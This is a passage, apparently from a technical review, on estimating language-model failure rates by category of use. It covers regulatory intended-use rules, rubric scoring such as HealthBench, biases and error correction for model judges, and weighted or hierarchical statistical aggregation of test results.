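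*EvalTree*, by Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2025), searches existing test results for areas where a model is weak. A language model describes the ability that each benchmark question requires, and software groups similar descriptions into a tree. The top of the tree covers the whole benchmark, and lower branches cover narrower abilities. The program then looks for branches where the tested model does significantly worse than a chosen standard. For example, a model with a good overall mathematics score might do badly on questions about counting arrangements of objects.

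A search through many small branches will also find some that look weak by chance. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of failing on any question, and a tree has 200 separate branches of 30 questions each. About five of those branches will have at least seven failures, a rate of 23% or more. Testers should therefore use such a search to propose categories, then measure each category's failure rate on new questions.

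### Following a stated purpose

Regulators usually start from what a product is for. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) assesses a medical device for its intended use, which the maker must state. The most common route to clearance requires the maker to show that a new device has the same intended use as one already on the market and is as safe and effective.

The FDA's 2018 authorisation of IDx-DR shows how well testing by category of use can work for a narrow system. The program examines photographs of the eye for damage in adults with diabetes. In a study of 900 patients at ten clinics, it gave the right result for about 87% of patients with more than mild damage and about 90% of those without it. The authorisation excluded some groups, such as people who had already had certain eye treatments. The product therefore had a defined population, a failure criterion, measured error rates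 and a list of excluded cases.

A general-purpose language model has no comparable intended use. If its maker doesn't offer it as a medical product, the FDA may have nothing to assess, even if millions of people ask it about their symptoms. A company can build a narrow medical product on the same model, but the model may still produce answers outside the product's intended use. In a November 2024 briefing paper for its advisers, the FDA acknowledged that uncertainty about what a generative system will produce can make the limits of its intended use hard to define.

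The European Union's AI Act also classifies systems by purpose. It treats a system as high-risk for uses such as choosing job applicants or marking exams, and for some safety roles in regulated products. Article 15 requires the provider of a high-risk system to declare its accuracy, and how the provider measured it, in the instructions for use. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, in The National Law Review (2026), reports that an amending law has moved the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

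Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to have an "appropriate" level of accuracy but sets no figure. Another article requires test data to be representative for the system's intended purpose. A provider could still declare one accuracy figure for a recruitment tool that works well for office jobs and badly for manual ones, so a customer would need separate results for each type of job. A general chatbot is not high-risk merely because someone could use it to choose job applicants, but a company that adapts one for that purpose can take on the duties of a provider.

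IMDA's starter kit is closer to a practical testing plan. It has developers list the common ways people will use their application, decide which risks matter for each, and set a pass mark before testing. For a medical chatbot, one use might be summarising a patient's history, where the summary could leave out a condition or invent one. Another might be advising how urgently a patient needs care, where the advice could be wrong or systematically worse for some groups.

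The kit also has a good solution for the residual category of a narrow application. Testers can put all unrelated questions in one category and count any attempt to answer them as a failure. For example, a shop's chatbot should explain the refund policy for a television, but should decline to discuss whether parents are responsible for their children's crimes. This solution doesn't work for a general chatbot, whose domain IMDA describes as "unbounded", because users expect it to answer almost anything.

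Bloomfield and Rushby give another reason to prefer narrow purposes. Engineers can work out how a system with one function might cause harm, whereas for a general-purpose model they would have to consider every function and setting. Designers can also block whole classes of harm in a narrow system. For example, a medical advice system doesn't need to explain how to make chemical weapons, so its designers can prevent it from querying the underlying model about them.

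Bloomfield and Rushby would divide a self-driving car's operating conditions into very narrow operational design domains, which they call micro-ODDs, each with its own safety guard. In traffic, a forward-looking radar could trigger the brakes, while on a motorway a longer-range camera could reduce the speed. A detector decides which guard to use, so the detector has to be dependable too. They think its task may be simple enough for software without AI.

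A language model service could similarly use a dose checker for questions about medicines and a citation checker for legal ones. But its detector would have to identify the type of question from its meaning, which is harder than recognising a motorway.

### One question in three schemes

Suppose the parent from the earlier example gives the model the leaflet's text and asks how many millilitres of syrup a 14-kilo child needs. The correct answer is 7.

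The study of ChatGPT's users would probably classify the parent's question about a child's medicine as practical guidance, because the parent wants advice for a particular child. Anthropic's latest classification might put it under guidance or under calculations. A reliability figure for guidance would cover many questions that involve no calculation, while a figure for calculations would cover many sums where a mistake would do no harm. A narrower cluster for children's medicines would be better, if it contained enough conversations to test.

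On the ADeLe scales, the question would probably get a low rating for mathematics, since it needs one multiplication and one division. It needs little medical knowledge, because the leaflet gives the dose. If the parent left out the leaflet, the knowledge rating would rise. The scales would correctly put these two versions in different groups, although both are about children's medicines. They would also group the question with other easy sums, so the assessor would have to record separately that a mistake could hurt a child.

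When categories are based on a system's stated purpose, the category of the parent's question depends on which system the parent asks. The question is in the domain of a pharmacy's dose calculator, and "7 millilitres" is a success. A shop's refund chatbot should decline the question, so the same reply there is a failure. The scheme can't categorise the question if the parent asks a general chatbot with no stated purpose.

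The pharmacy's division is the most useful to this parent, because it defines what counts as a failure and gives a reason to test such questions thoroughly. But it exists only because the pharmacy limited what its product does. The provider of a general chatbot would have to create a category for children's doses itself. It could find such questions in its logs, then divide them by difficulty according to whether a leaflet is provided.

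### When software picks the wrong category

A large service needs software to sort its requests, and even a small error rate can spoil the figures for a rare category. Suppose a model fails on 10% of medical questions and 1% of all others. The sorting software puts 5% of the medical questions under "other" and 5% of the others under "medical". The effect depends on how common medical questions are:

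| True share of medical questions | Share labelled medical | Part of the "medical" label that isn't medical | Failure rate under the "medical" label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 5% | 9.6% |
| 10% | 14% | 32% | 7.1% |
| 1% | 5.9% | 84% | 2.4% |

In the last row, 10,000 requests would include 100 medical questions, 95 of which are labeled correctly. Another 495 requests, out of the 9,900 that aren't medical, are mislabeled as medical. The "medical" category therefore contains 590 requests, most of them easy questions about something else, and its measured failure rate is 2.4% instead of 10%.

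The overall failure rate is still correct if the provider takes the shares and the failure rates from the same sorted sample, because each failure counts once, whatever its label. The total is wrong if the provider mixes sources. For example, if experts pick genuine medical questions for the tests and find a failure rate of 10%, but the provider uses the software's figure of 5.9% for the share, the estimated total is 0.059 × 10% + 0.941 × 1% = 1.53%, while the true total is 1.09%.

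A provider that knows the software's error rate can correct the share of requests labeled medical. It subtracts the 5% error rate from the 5.9% share and divides by the difference between 95% and 5%, which gives (0.059 − 0.05) ÷ 0.90 = 1%. For rare categories, however, a small mistake in the error rate can greatly change the result. If the provider wrongly believed the error rate was 5.5%, the calculation would give 0.45%, less than half the true share. Having people check a sample of the requests with each label is safer, though they would have to check many labeled "other" to find the few medical questions among them.

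The mistakes are also unlikely to be random. A question like "14kg how many ml" is harder to recognise as medical than a full sentence about a child's medicine, and it may be harder to answer correctly too. If the software mostly puts such questions in the wrong category, the questions left in the medical category will be easier than medical questions in general, and the model will look more reliable on medical questions than it is.

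Sorting errors matter more when the label also decides how the service handles a request. If a service sends questions labelled medical to a dose checker, and it mislabels 5% of the 100,000 medical questions it gets each day, 5,000 a day miss the check. The provider could lower the threshold for the medical label so that doubtful questions are checked too. This would catch more medical questions but also send more non-medical ones to the checker.

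An assessor can avoid some of these problems by defining the category as "requests that this version of the software labels medical". The 2.4% is then the correct failure rate for the category, and the service can recognise every request in it. But the category is no longer even, because it mixes medical questions that fail 10% of the time with others that fail 1%. The parent would see a failure rate of 2.4% when the risk for their question is about four times as high.

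### Whether topics predict failure

One objection to dividing uses by topic, such as law, medicine or cooking, is that the topic may have little to do with why a model fails. For example, a topic label would not reveal that the reliability of filtered biographies varied with how well known the person was, or that most of the wrong answers on Humanity's First Exam came from visual mistakes.

Reliability also seems to vary somewhat by topic. In tests by Rubashevskii and colleagues, filtered answers about movies were fully correct much more often than filtered answers about artworks.

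But a topic may predict failure just because it is correlated with another feature of the requests. In a hypothetical service, a model fails on 10% of requests with a long attachment and 1% of those without, whatever the topic. If 80% of legal requests and 10% of cooking requests have a long attachment, the model fails on 8.2% of legal requests and 1.9% of cooking requests. These rates are correct for the service's current users as a whole, but the model would fail on only 1% of requests from a law student who asks short questions without attachments, and on 10% of those from a cook who always uploads whole recipe books.

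The ADeLe results support looking for such causes, since ratings of what a question requires predicted success on new benchmarks better than the question's wording did. Tunctürk and colleagues likewise recommend dividing use by features that predict difficulty, such as the task type, the difficulty of the input and the evidence available to the model. An assessor can check whether reliability is even enough within a topic by comparing failure rates, for example between long and short requests or common and rare languages.

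Topics are still needed because they help determine which expert should judge an answer, what counts as a failure and how much harm a failure could do. A sensible scheme would therefore start with topics or purposes, then use features visible in the request to divide them further where failure rates differ.

Even a modest division by topic and difficulty requires a lot of testing. Ten topics with three levels of difficulty make 30 categories, and supporting a 1% limit on the failure rate in each takes nearly 9,000 failure-free tests in total, or about 750 hours of expert time. A provider that can't do this much testing could keep the three levels only for topics where a failure is serious, and report a single figure for each of the other topics.

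## How is a failure recognised when there is no single right answer?

A letter of condolence has no single right answer, so someone has to decide whether a model's version is good enough. Even when a question has one right answer, like the syrup dose, a model can add advice that may be helpful, useless or dangerous. Assessors therefore need different oracles, or checks for failure, for different tasks, and each oracle can miss some failures.

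### Matching the check to the task

| Check | Suitable task | A failure it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Running code, or comparing with a known answer | Adding up an invoice | A mistake that no test input triggers |
| Rubric, a list of criteria with points | Answering a health question | A mistake that nobody listed |
| Expert judgement | Reviewing a contract | A mistake that also looks right to the expert |
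| The user's preference | Setting the tone of an email | A false statement that the user believes |

Suppose a model writes a function that averages a list of numbers. The function crashes on an empty list, but none of its 20 tests includes one, so it passes them all. A program that compares replies with a known answer can reject correct replies and accept wrong ones. If it looks for "7 ml" in a reply about a child's medicine, it may reject "seven millilitres", and it will accept a reply that gives the right dose but wrongly tells the parent to repeat it every hour.

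Experts can notice mistakes that nobody listed in advance, but they often disagree. In *JHealthBench-L* (Hisada, Orimo and colleagues, 2026), two physicians independently judged whether a model's replies met each of 911 criteria for health advice, and they agreed on 75.6% of them. If every criterion has a right verdict, one physician was wrong each time they disagreed, so their average error rate was at least 12%. An assessor can't use such verdicts to measure a failure rate of 1% without correcting for the errors.

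Users are the best judges of whether an email has the tone they wanted, but often can't tell whether a medical answer is true. Those who notice a failure may not report it. Suppose 500 of 10,000 answers are failures, and users notice 200 of them but click "thumbs down" on only 40. The provider receives complaints about 0.4% of answers, when the true failure rate is 5%.

Asking which of two answers is better doesn't give a failure rate, because both answers could be failures or both could be good enough. In OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026), physicians rated answers from GPT-5.5 Instant above answers that other physicians had written with unlimited time and internet access. The physicians also checked for specific failures, such as missing a warning sign, and those results are more useful for a reliability claim than the ratings.

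### Grading failures by severity

A single failure rate hides differences in severity. In this made-up example, two assistants both fail on 5% of requests:

| Severity | Example | Assistant A | Assistant B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Awkward phrase | 4.0% | 1.0% |
| 2 | Request left unresolved | 0.9% | 2.0% |
| 3 | Wrong medical advice | 0.1% | 2.0% |

B gives wrong medical advice 20 times as often as A. An assessor can report each grade separately so that a developer can't make up for wrong advice by fixing awkward phrases. If the assessor combined the grades into one score, for example by counting wrong advice as ten times as bad as an awkward phrase, fixing ten phrases would offset one extra piece of wrong advice.

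Zhao's customer-support claim counts only failures of severity 3 or higher. These might include giving seriously wrong billing guidance, revealing private account details, and telling a customer that a dispute is settled when it isn't.

A claim of this kind depends on where graders set the threshold. *One note in three* (2026) examined AI scribes, programs that write up medical consultations. A physician graded 20 facts without seeing the grades that two models had agreed on, and gave the same grade to 14 of them. The other six differed by one grade, but the physician kept the top grade for just three of the seven facts that the models had graded critical. The sample is tiny, and the physician had written the grading rules, but a count of critical failures could clearly change a lot with the grader.

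### How a rubric is written and scored

OpenAI's HealthBench, released in 2025, is probably the best-known rubric-based test of open-ended answers. According to *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025), 262 physicians from 60 countries helped develop it, and it contains 5,000 health conversations. Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench* reports 48,562 distinct criteria and quotes OpenAI as saying that the conversations "were selected for difficulty".

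Physicians wrote separate criteria for each conversation. Each criterion is worth between −10 and 10 points, with negative points for things a reply should not do. *Does the Citation Matter?* (Agnoli, Barna and colleagues, 2026) quotes two of these criteria. A reply gains 7 points if it "states that antibiotics do not treat viral infections", and loses 8 if it recommends a double dose of the blood thinner warfarin after a missed dose.

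A language model reads the reply and decides whether it meets each criterion. The score for the conversation is the sum of the points for the criteria the reply meets, divided by the largest possible total. The tested model's overall score is the average across conversations, or zero if that average is negative.

An invented rubric for the syrup question shows why this score is not a success rate. Reply A is only "7 millilitres". Reply B gives the dose as 70 millilitres but adds sensible advice.

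| Criterion | Points | Reply A | Reply B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives the dose as 7 ml | 8 | 8 | 0 |
| Tells the parent to check the strength on the bottle | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Recommends an oral syringe | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Says how long to wait before another dose | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Score | 20 | 40% | 60% |

The dangerous reply scores higher. A criterion that deducts 10 points for an overdose would cut B's score to 10%, but someone has to think of adding it. The assessor could turn the rubric into a test of reliability by naming the most important criteria and failing any reply that breaks one of them, whatever its total score.

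Agnoli and colleagues used HealthBench to grade Google's AI Overviews, the summaries that appear above search results. The Overviews earned 38.2% of the available points. They scored 54.2% for accuracy but only 21.6% for completeness, so much of the shortfall came from omissions. Some rubrics listed a specific inaccurate or harmful claim to avoid, and 22.2% of the Overviews for those questions contained one. The 22.2% is much closer to a failure rate than the 38.2%, although difficult questions may have raised it.

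Researchers in this area usually measure agreement between graders with macro-F1. For the verdict "met", F1 is twice the number of criteria that both graders mark as met, divided by the total number of "met" marks from the two graders. If both mark the same 60 criteria as met and each marks 20 that the other doesn't, F1 is 120 ÷ 160, or 0.75. Macro-F1 is the average of this figure and the same figure for "not met", so a grader can't score well just by always giving the more common verdict. On 3,000 examples that physicians had graded, Agnoli and colleagues found a macro-F1 of 0.707 between GPT-4.1 and the physicians, and 0.681 between the physicians themselves.

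*An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) likewise accepts an automatic grader if it agrees with the majority verdict of three physicians about as well as individual physicians do. This is a sensible test of whether a model can replace a physician as a grader. But if physicians often disagree, a grader can pass the test and still make too many mistakes to measure a low failure rate.

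### What a rubric misses

In *When Rubrics Fail*, Farrow, Li and colleagues (2026) tested whether rubrics detect known mistakes. They took OpenAI o3's answers to medical questions and had another model insert one error into each, such as a wrong dose or diagnosis. The same rubric and grader then scored both versions. Twelve clinical reviewers checked 117 of the pairs, with two reviewers per pair, and in 80.3% of the reviews, the reviewer concluded that the error would change the diagnosis or treatment.

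The original answer and its altered version most often got the same HealthBench score. Someone who tried to pick the original from the scores alone, tossing a coin when they were equal, would be right only about 60% of the time. Wrong doses were among the errors that rubrics detected least well, although reviewers strongly agreed that they mattered. It is hard to list every possible wrong dose in a rubric, even when the right treatment can be listed in advance.

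The errors were artificial, so these results don't show how often rubrics miss a model's own mistakes. Farrow and colleagues also tried checking individual claims against web searches. In 380 pairs with tied scores, this caught about 78% of the inserted errors, but it also flagged claims in 55% of the original answers. Some of those claims may have been real mistakes, since nobody had verified the original answers.

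The wording of criteria also affects scores. HealthBench Professional, a 2026 successor based on clinicians' real chats, has 525 conversations and 1,135 criteria. Some criteria give full points for "at least one of the following". Dixit and Hosseini (2026), in *Are We Grading Properly?*, split these into separate criteria, divided the points among them and regraded the same answers. Scores on the affected conversations fell by up to 15.9 percentage points. Splitting criteria that required "all of the following" raised scores by 18.9 points, because answers could earn partial credit. The ranking of six models stayed the same, so this problem matters less for choosing between models than for stating how good one is.

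Splitting criteria into yes-or-no questions may also make grading more consistent. In *RubricsTree* (2026), a system that did this had an agreement of 0.79 with six experts, compared with 0.43 for one that gave broader scores. The measure corrects for chance agreement, and 1 is perfect.

A few criteria may be wrong. *Position* (2026) compared HealthBench Professional's criteria with medical guidelines, using a language model and some manual checks. It classified 881 of the 985 clinical criteria as supported by the guidelines and 28 as contradicting them.

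Other criteria are correct only in some countries. A translated criterion might require a foreign emergency number, so a reply that correctly tells someone in Japan to call 119 would fail. When Hisada and colleagues adapted criteria to Japan, 17.7% of the verdicts on the changed criteria flipped, compared with 7.3% when they repeated the grading without changes. An assessor therefore needs a rubric written for the users covered by the reliability claim.

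### How model judges are biased

A model can grade thousands of answers in the time an expert takes to grade a few, but its grades may depend on things unrelated to quality.

Position bias affects judges that compare two answers, but not those that see one at a time. Testers can detect it by swapping the answers and asking again. In *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a test in several languages, judges of overall quality gave the same verdict in both orders 70.3% of the time. They chose whichever answer came first 16.4% of the time, and whichever came second 5.4%. Testers can count such inconsistent verdicts as ties.

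Judges also tend to prefer long answers. People may reasonably prefer them too, since a longer answer can contain more useful information, so *PRIMEAPE* compares the judges' preference with that of human raters. GPT-4o-mini's preference for longer answers exceeded people's by 11.3 points and Llama-3.3-70B's by 9.9, while two smaller models preferred them slightly less than people did. None of these is a leading model of late 2026, so the figures may not apply to current judges. *MM-JudgeBias* (2026) found that judges able to read images were more sensitive to wordiness than to the order of answers.

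Self-preference, a judge's tendency to favour its own answers, is harder to measure because a model that ranks its own answer highest may be right. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) reviews several studies that try to separate bias from real differences in quality. One approach is to compare a judge's ranking of its own answer with other judges' rankings of it. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) did this for medical answers and found self-preference in every judge it tested. It was strongest in two GPT models, which ranked second and fourth in overall performance. A provider that uses its own model to judge its own service may therefore report too few failures.

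### Correcting for the judge's mistakes

An assessor who knows how often a judge makes mistakes can correct the measured failure rate, just as a provider can correct the share of requests that its software labels medical. The detection rate is the share of real failures that the judge flags, and the false-alarm rate is the share of good answers it flags. Flags come from both groups:

$$\text{observed rate} = \text{true rate} \times \text{detection rate} + (1-\text{true rate}) \times \text{false-alarm rate}$$

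Rearranging gives the correction:

$$\text{true rate} = \frac{\text{observed rate} - \text{false-alarm rate}}{\text{detection rate} - \text{false-alarm rate}}$$

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) traces the method to a 1978 paper by Rogan and Gladen, who devised it for imperfect screening tests.

Suppose a judge flags 80% of failures and 3% of good answers, and flags 5% of answers overall. The true failure rate is (0.05 − 0.03) ÷ (0.80 − 0.03), or 2.6%. Out of 1,000 answers, about 26 are failures, and the judge flags 21 of them. It also flags 29 of the 974 good answers, so more than half of its 50 flags are false alarms.

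The result depends heavily on the false-alarm rate:

| False-alarm rate | Corrected failure rate |
|---|---|
| 0% | 6.3% |
| 1% | 5.1% |
| 2% | 3.8% |
| 3% | 2.6% |
| 4% | 1.3% |
| 5% | 0% |

The detection rate matters much less here than the false-alarm rate. With false alarms kept at 3%, lowering the detection rate from 80% to 70% gives an estimated failure rate of 3.0%, and raising it to 90% gives 2.3%. When failures are rare, assessors should therefore spend most of their checking time on good answers, to find out how often the judge wrongly flags them.

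Correcting for the judge's false alarms can take a lot of expert checking. If experts identify 300 good answers and the judge flags nine of them as failures, the false-alarm rate could plausibly be from 1.4% to 5.6%, so the corrected failure rate could be from 0 to 4.6%. With 3,000 good answers and 90 flags, the range for the corrected failure rate narrows to about 1.7% to 3.4%. But if experts judged 3,000 random answers without using the judge and found 2.6% to be failures, they would get a narrower range of 2.1% to 3.2%.

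If the observed rate is lower than the false-alarm rate, the formula gives a negative number. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used the correction to estimate how often scientific reviewers make similar comments. Its classifier had a false-alarm rate of 3.2%, so the researchers set the estimate to zero whenever the observed rate was below 3.2%. They calculated that false-alarm rate from only three false alarms in 94 cases.

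A judge's error rates can also change with the model it is judging. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, compared judges on multiple-choice questions with known answers. The detection rate minus the false-alarm rate is 0 for a useless judge and 1 for a perfect one. For Mistral Large judging biology answers, this difference was 0.38 on answers from Qwen 2.5 7B but only 0.09 on those from Gemma 3 12B. The correction divides by this difference, so a value close to zero greatly magnifies small mistakes. In one of Fiedler's comparisons, using the same error rates for both models gave a confident result in favour of the wrong one.

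The same issue affects monitoring. OpenAI reports that automatic monitors flagged possible factual problems in 71% fewer of ChatGPT's health answers after two months, but doesn't give the rates. If the monitors' error rates stayed the same, real errors fell by at least 71%, because false alarms would not have fallen. If, for example, flags fell from 10% to 2.9% of answers and the false-alarm rate was 2%, real errors fell by 89%. But a new model may also trigger fewer false alarms because it words its answers differently. OpenAI would need experts to check answers from both periods to know how much of the fall was real.

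### Combining expert and machine labels

Prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, combines a small sample that experts have judged with a much larger one that only a model has judged. Fiedler gives a later version of it, which for failure rates is

$$\hat p = \text{expert rate} + \lambda\,(\text{judge's rate on the large sample} - \text{judge's rate on the small sample})$$

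The weight $\lambda$ depends on how well the judge's verdicts predict the experts' verdicts.

Suppose experts judge a random 3,000 answers and find that 2.8% are failures. The model judge flags 5.3% of the same answers, but only 5.0% of another 100,000, so the smaller sample probably contains slightly more failures than usual. If the judge flags 80% of failures and 3% of acceptable answers, the best weight for the difference between the two flag rates is about 0.41. The estimate is then 2.8% + 0.41 × (5.0% − 5.3%), or about 2.7%.

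The correction is small, but the estimate is more precise. With this judge, the 3,000 expert verdicts give an estimate about as precise as 4,400 would on their own. With a judge that detected 95% of failures and had only 0.5% false alarms, the estimate would be about as precise as one from 14,000 expert verdicts alone. The original version of the method uses a weight of 1, which would make the estimate with the weaker judge less precise than one from the experts' results alone.

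Like any test sample, the experts' sample has to represent the population the claim is about. The Rogan–Gladen correction allows a sample of mostly difficult questions, which is why Lee and colleagues prefer it. But it works only if the judge makes mistakes at the same rates on easy and difficult questions, and Fiedler's results give reason to doubt that error rates carry over. A random expert sample is safer whenever the assessor can get one.

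### Mistakes that every judge makes

Adding model judges helps less than it seems to, because they often make the same mistakes. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, studied ten judges whose errors had an average correlation of 0.21. Using the same formula as for many answers from one user, 10 ÷ (1 + 9 × 0.21), the ten judges provided about as much information as 3.5 independent ones. In up to 28% of comparisons, the difference between two systems was significant only if the analysis ignored these shared errors.

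*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that a panel of nine judges was equivalent to only 2.2 independent ones. All nine were wrong on the same 5.1% of items. If their errors had been independent, this would have happened on fewer than one item in the whole test.

Choosing better judges doesn't necessarily help. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors were more strongly correlated among accurate models and among models from the same developer. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that specialised grading models shared many errors with general language models.

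As Zhao points out, agreement between judges can't reveal a bias they all share. Suppose a health authority halves the recommended dose of a medicine, but most text about it still gives the old dose. A model may recommend the old dose, and nine judge models trained on the same text may all mark that answer as correct. An expert who has read the new guidance would notice the error, but only if the question is in the sample the expert checks.

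## How would results by category combine into one reliability claim?

An assessor can multiply each category's failure rate by its share of use and add up the products. This is the sum that defines a failure probability, with categories in place of single demands:

$$\hat p = \sum_k w_k\,\frac{f_k}{n_k}$$

Here $w_k$ is the share of use in category $k$, and $f_k$ is the number of failures in $n_k$ tests of that category. The result depends on the shares and leaves out untested uses.

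### One set of tests, two customers

Suppose a company sells an assistant for office work. The company knows from its logs what people use the assistant for, and experts have correctly judged random samples of answers in three categories. Nobody has tested the residual category.

| Category | Share of use | Failures | Failure rate | Contribution to the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letters | 50% | 15 in 3,000 tests | 0.5% | 0.25 points |
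| Questions about company rules | 30% | 20 in 1,000 tests | 2% | 0.60 points |
| Calculations | 15% | 30 in 600 tests | 5% | 0.75 points |
| Everything else | 5% | no tests | unknown | 0 to 5 points |

The tested categories contribute 1.6 percentage points. Calculations are only 15% of use but cause nearly half of these failures.

The company needs to weight each category's failure rate by its share of use, which gives a failure rate of 1.6% ÷ 0.95, or 1.7%, across the three tested categories. The raw counts, 65 failures in 4,600 tests, give only 1.4% because letters, the easiest category, made up 65% of the tests but only 53% of the use those tests covered.

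If $p_k$ is the measured failure rate in each category, the standard error of the tested contribution is

$$\sqrt{\sum_k w_k^2\,\frac{p_k(1-p_k)}{n_k}}$$

which comes to 0.2 points here. The tested contribution is therefore between about 1.2 and 2.0 points, with 95% confidence. This formula treats the tests as independent tosses of a weighted coin. Repeated evaluations often vary more than that, especially for agents, according to Buran and Čadek, in *Benchmarks as Random Variables*. If the variance in every category were twice what the formula assumes, the standard error would be 0.28 points.

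The untested 5% matters far more. The total is 1.6% if the assistant never fails on those requests and 6.6% if it always does. Further tests of letters can't narrow this range. As Zhao puts it, weighting cannot replace observations from parts of use that the tests excluded. But a modest test of the untested requests would narrow it considerably. If a random sample of 300 produced 12 failures, a rate of 4%, this category would add 0.2 points and bring the total to 1.8%, with a standard error still close to 0.2 points.

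Now suppose an accountancy firm buys the same assistant. Its staff use it for letters 25% of the time, for questions about rules 30% and for calculations 40%, with 5% left over. The company can reuse its results with the new shares:

$$0.25 \times 0.5\% + 0.30 \times 2\% + 0.40 \times 5\% \approx 2.7\%$$

The tested contribution is 2.7 points instead of 1.6, although the assistant and the tests are the same. The standard error doubles to 0.4 points because the 600 tests of calculations now count for much more. The company can make this estimate without new tests, which is the main advantage of keeping results separate by category. The estimate is valid only if the requests within each category are alike for both customers, and an accountant's calculations may well be harder.

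Mistakes in the shares carry over directly to the total. If calculations were really 20% of the original customers' use and letters 45%, the tested contribution would be 1.8 points. That shift is as large as the standard error, which doesn't account for mistakes in the shares.

### When dividing the tests helps

Software engineers have long argued about whether to test a program on random inputs or to divide its inputs into groups and test each group, which they call partition testing. In 1990 the computer scientists Dick Hamlet and Ross Taylor confirmed earlier findings that partition testing often has little advantage over random testing, even though it ensures that no group goes untested. It helped most when testers drew the groups narrowly around inputs they expected to cause failures, and it did little to increase confidence in a program that passed all its tests.

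Elaine Weyuker and Bingchiang Jeng showed in 1991 that partition testing can be much better or much worse than random testing at finding a failure. Suppose a program reads 100 equally common types of form and fails on every form of one type. A hundred random tests have a 63% chance of including that type, while one test of each type is certain to include it.

Now suppose two categories are equally common, and the program fails on 2% of inputs in one and never in the other. A hundred random tests again have a 63% chance of finding a failure. A tester who spends 90 tests on the safe category and 10 on the other has only an 18% chance of finding one.

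Testers can avoid this risk by using proportional allocation, which gives each category a share of the tests equal to its share of use. The chance that all $n$ tests pass is then

$$\prod_k (1-p_k)^{w_k n} \le \Big(1-\sum_k w_k p_k\Big)^n$$

The right-hand side is the chance that $n$ random tests all pass. The inequality holds because a weighted geometric mean is never larger than the corresponding arithmetic mean. Proportional allocation is therefore at least as likely as random testing to find a failure, though the gain can be tiny. With the two categories above, the chance of finding a failure rises from 63.4% to 63.6%.

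For a reliability claim, the precision of the estimate matters more than the chance of finding a failure. Here are four ways the company could have spent its 4,600 tests on the three known categories:

| Method | Letters | Rules | Calculations | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random sampling (average numbers) | 2,421 | 1,453 | 726 | 0.180 points |
| Proportional allocation | 2,421 | 1,453 | 726 | 0.179 points |
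| The company's own choice | 3,000 | 1,000 | 600 | 0.199 points |
| Optimal allocation | 1,475 | 1,757 | 1,368 | 0.162 points |

The company did worse than random sampling because it spent most of its tests on letters, which rarely fail. Proportional allocation barely improves on random sampling, because most of the uncertainty comes from not knowing which requests will fail within each category. Optimal allocation, usually named after the statistician Jerzy Neyman, makes the number of tests in each category proportional to $w_k\sqrt{p_k(1-p_k)}$. It moves tests to categories that are common or have high failure rates. Here, it makes 4,600 tests as informative as about 5,700 random ones.

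The gain is larger when a rare, recognisable kind of request causes most of the failures. If 1% of requests fail 30% of the time and the rest fail 0.1% of the time, optimal allocation estimates the overall failure rate as precisely as about three times as many random tests. But testers have to estimate the failure rate of each category first, usually with a small pilot test.

Random sampling from all use doesn't require knowing each category's share of use, and about 230 of the 4,600 requests would automatically come from the residual category. A provider that wants only one figure for its present users should therefore usually sample at random. Testing by category is more useful when customers differ, or when the provider is worried about rare and serious failures.

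### Sharing evidence between categories

Some categories will have too few tests to give a useful estimate on their own. Suppose only ten of the company's 600 calculations involved payslips, and the assistant failed on two. That is a failure rate of 20%, with a 95% interval from about 3% to 56%. The company could apply the 5% rate for all calculations, but that would ignore a sign that payslips are harder.

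Partial pooling is a compromise between these options. In one common version, the estimate is

$$\frac{f + \mu\nu}{n + \nu}$$

where $\mu$ is the typical failure rate of related categories, and $\nu$ is the number of tests that this background information is worth. With $\mu = 5\%$ and $\nu = 40$, the estimate for payslips is (2 + 2) ÷ (10 + 40), or 8%. If the assistant had failed on 200 payslips out of 1,000, the same formula would give 19%, because the direct evidence would outweigh the background.

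A hierarchical Bayesian model also estimates $\mu$ and $\nu$ from the results. If related categories have similar failure rates, $\nu$ will be large and the model will pull the estimates for small categories strongly towards the average. Statisticians in medicine and education have used such models for decades. *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025), from the UK's AI Security Institute, adapted them for AI tests and came with software. Its models cover ordinary question sets and tests of agents, and they give a full range of plausible values instead of a single score.

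*Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation* (2026) compares hierarchical models with simpler methods. Methods that ignored the grouping of results gave biased estimates, which could make two AI models look different when they weren't. The cluster bootstrap accounts for the grouping by repeatedly resampling whole groups of results to see how much the answer changes, but its estimates changed substantially with the amount of data. On a test of agents, the hierarchical model's estimate of the effect of reasoning was four times less sensitive to the amount of data.

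### HIP-LLM

HiBayES assumes that the test questions already represent real use. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues drop this assumption in HIP-LLM, the method behind their definition of language model reliability. HIP-LLM has three levels: subdomains such as two kinds of coding task, domains such as coding, and the whole model. It partially pools evidence across subdomains within a domain but keeps domains separate. At each level, the assessor enters a usage weight for every part, and the method computes the same kind of weighted sum as in the office example.

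HIP-LLM also handles disagreement about the prior. Two reasonable people might give different values for the background information about payslips. If $\mu$ could be anywhere from 3% to 7% and $\nu$ from 10 to 100, two failures in ten tests would give an estimate between 4.5% and 13.5%. With 200 failures in 1,000 tests, the estimate would be between 18.5% and 19.9%. HIP-LLM does a more elaborate version of this calculation over a set of priors and reports the range, so readers can see how much the conclusion depends on the assessor's opinions.

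An assessor can express those opinions fairly naturally. In one of the paper's examples, the assessor thinks a model will succeed on 80% to 90% of reasoning tasks, and holds this belief about as firmly as if it came from 30 to 100 earlier tests.

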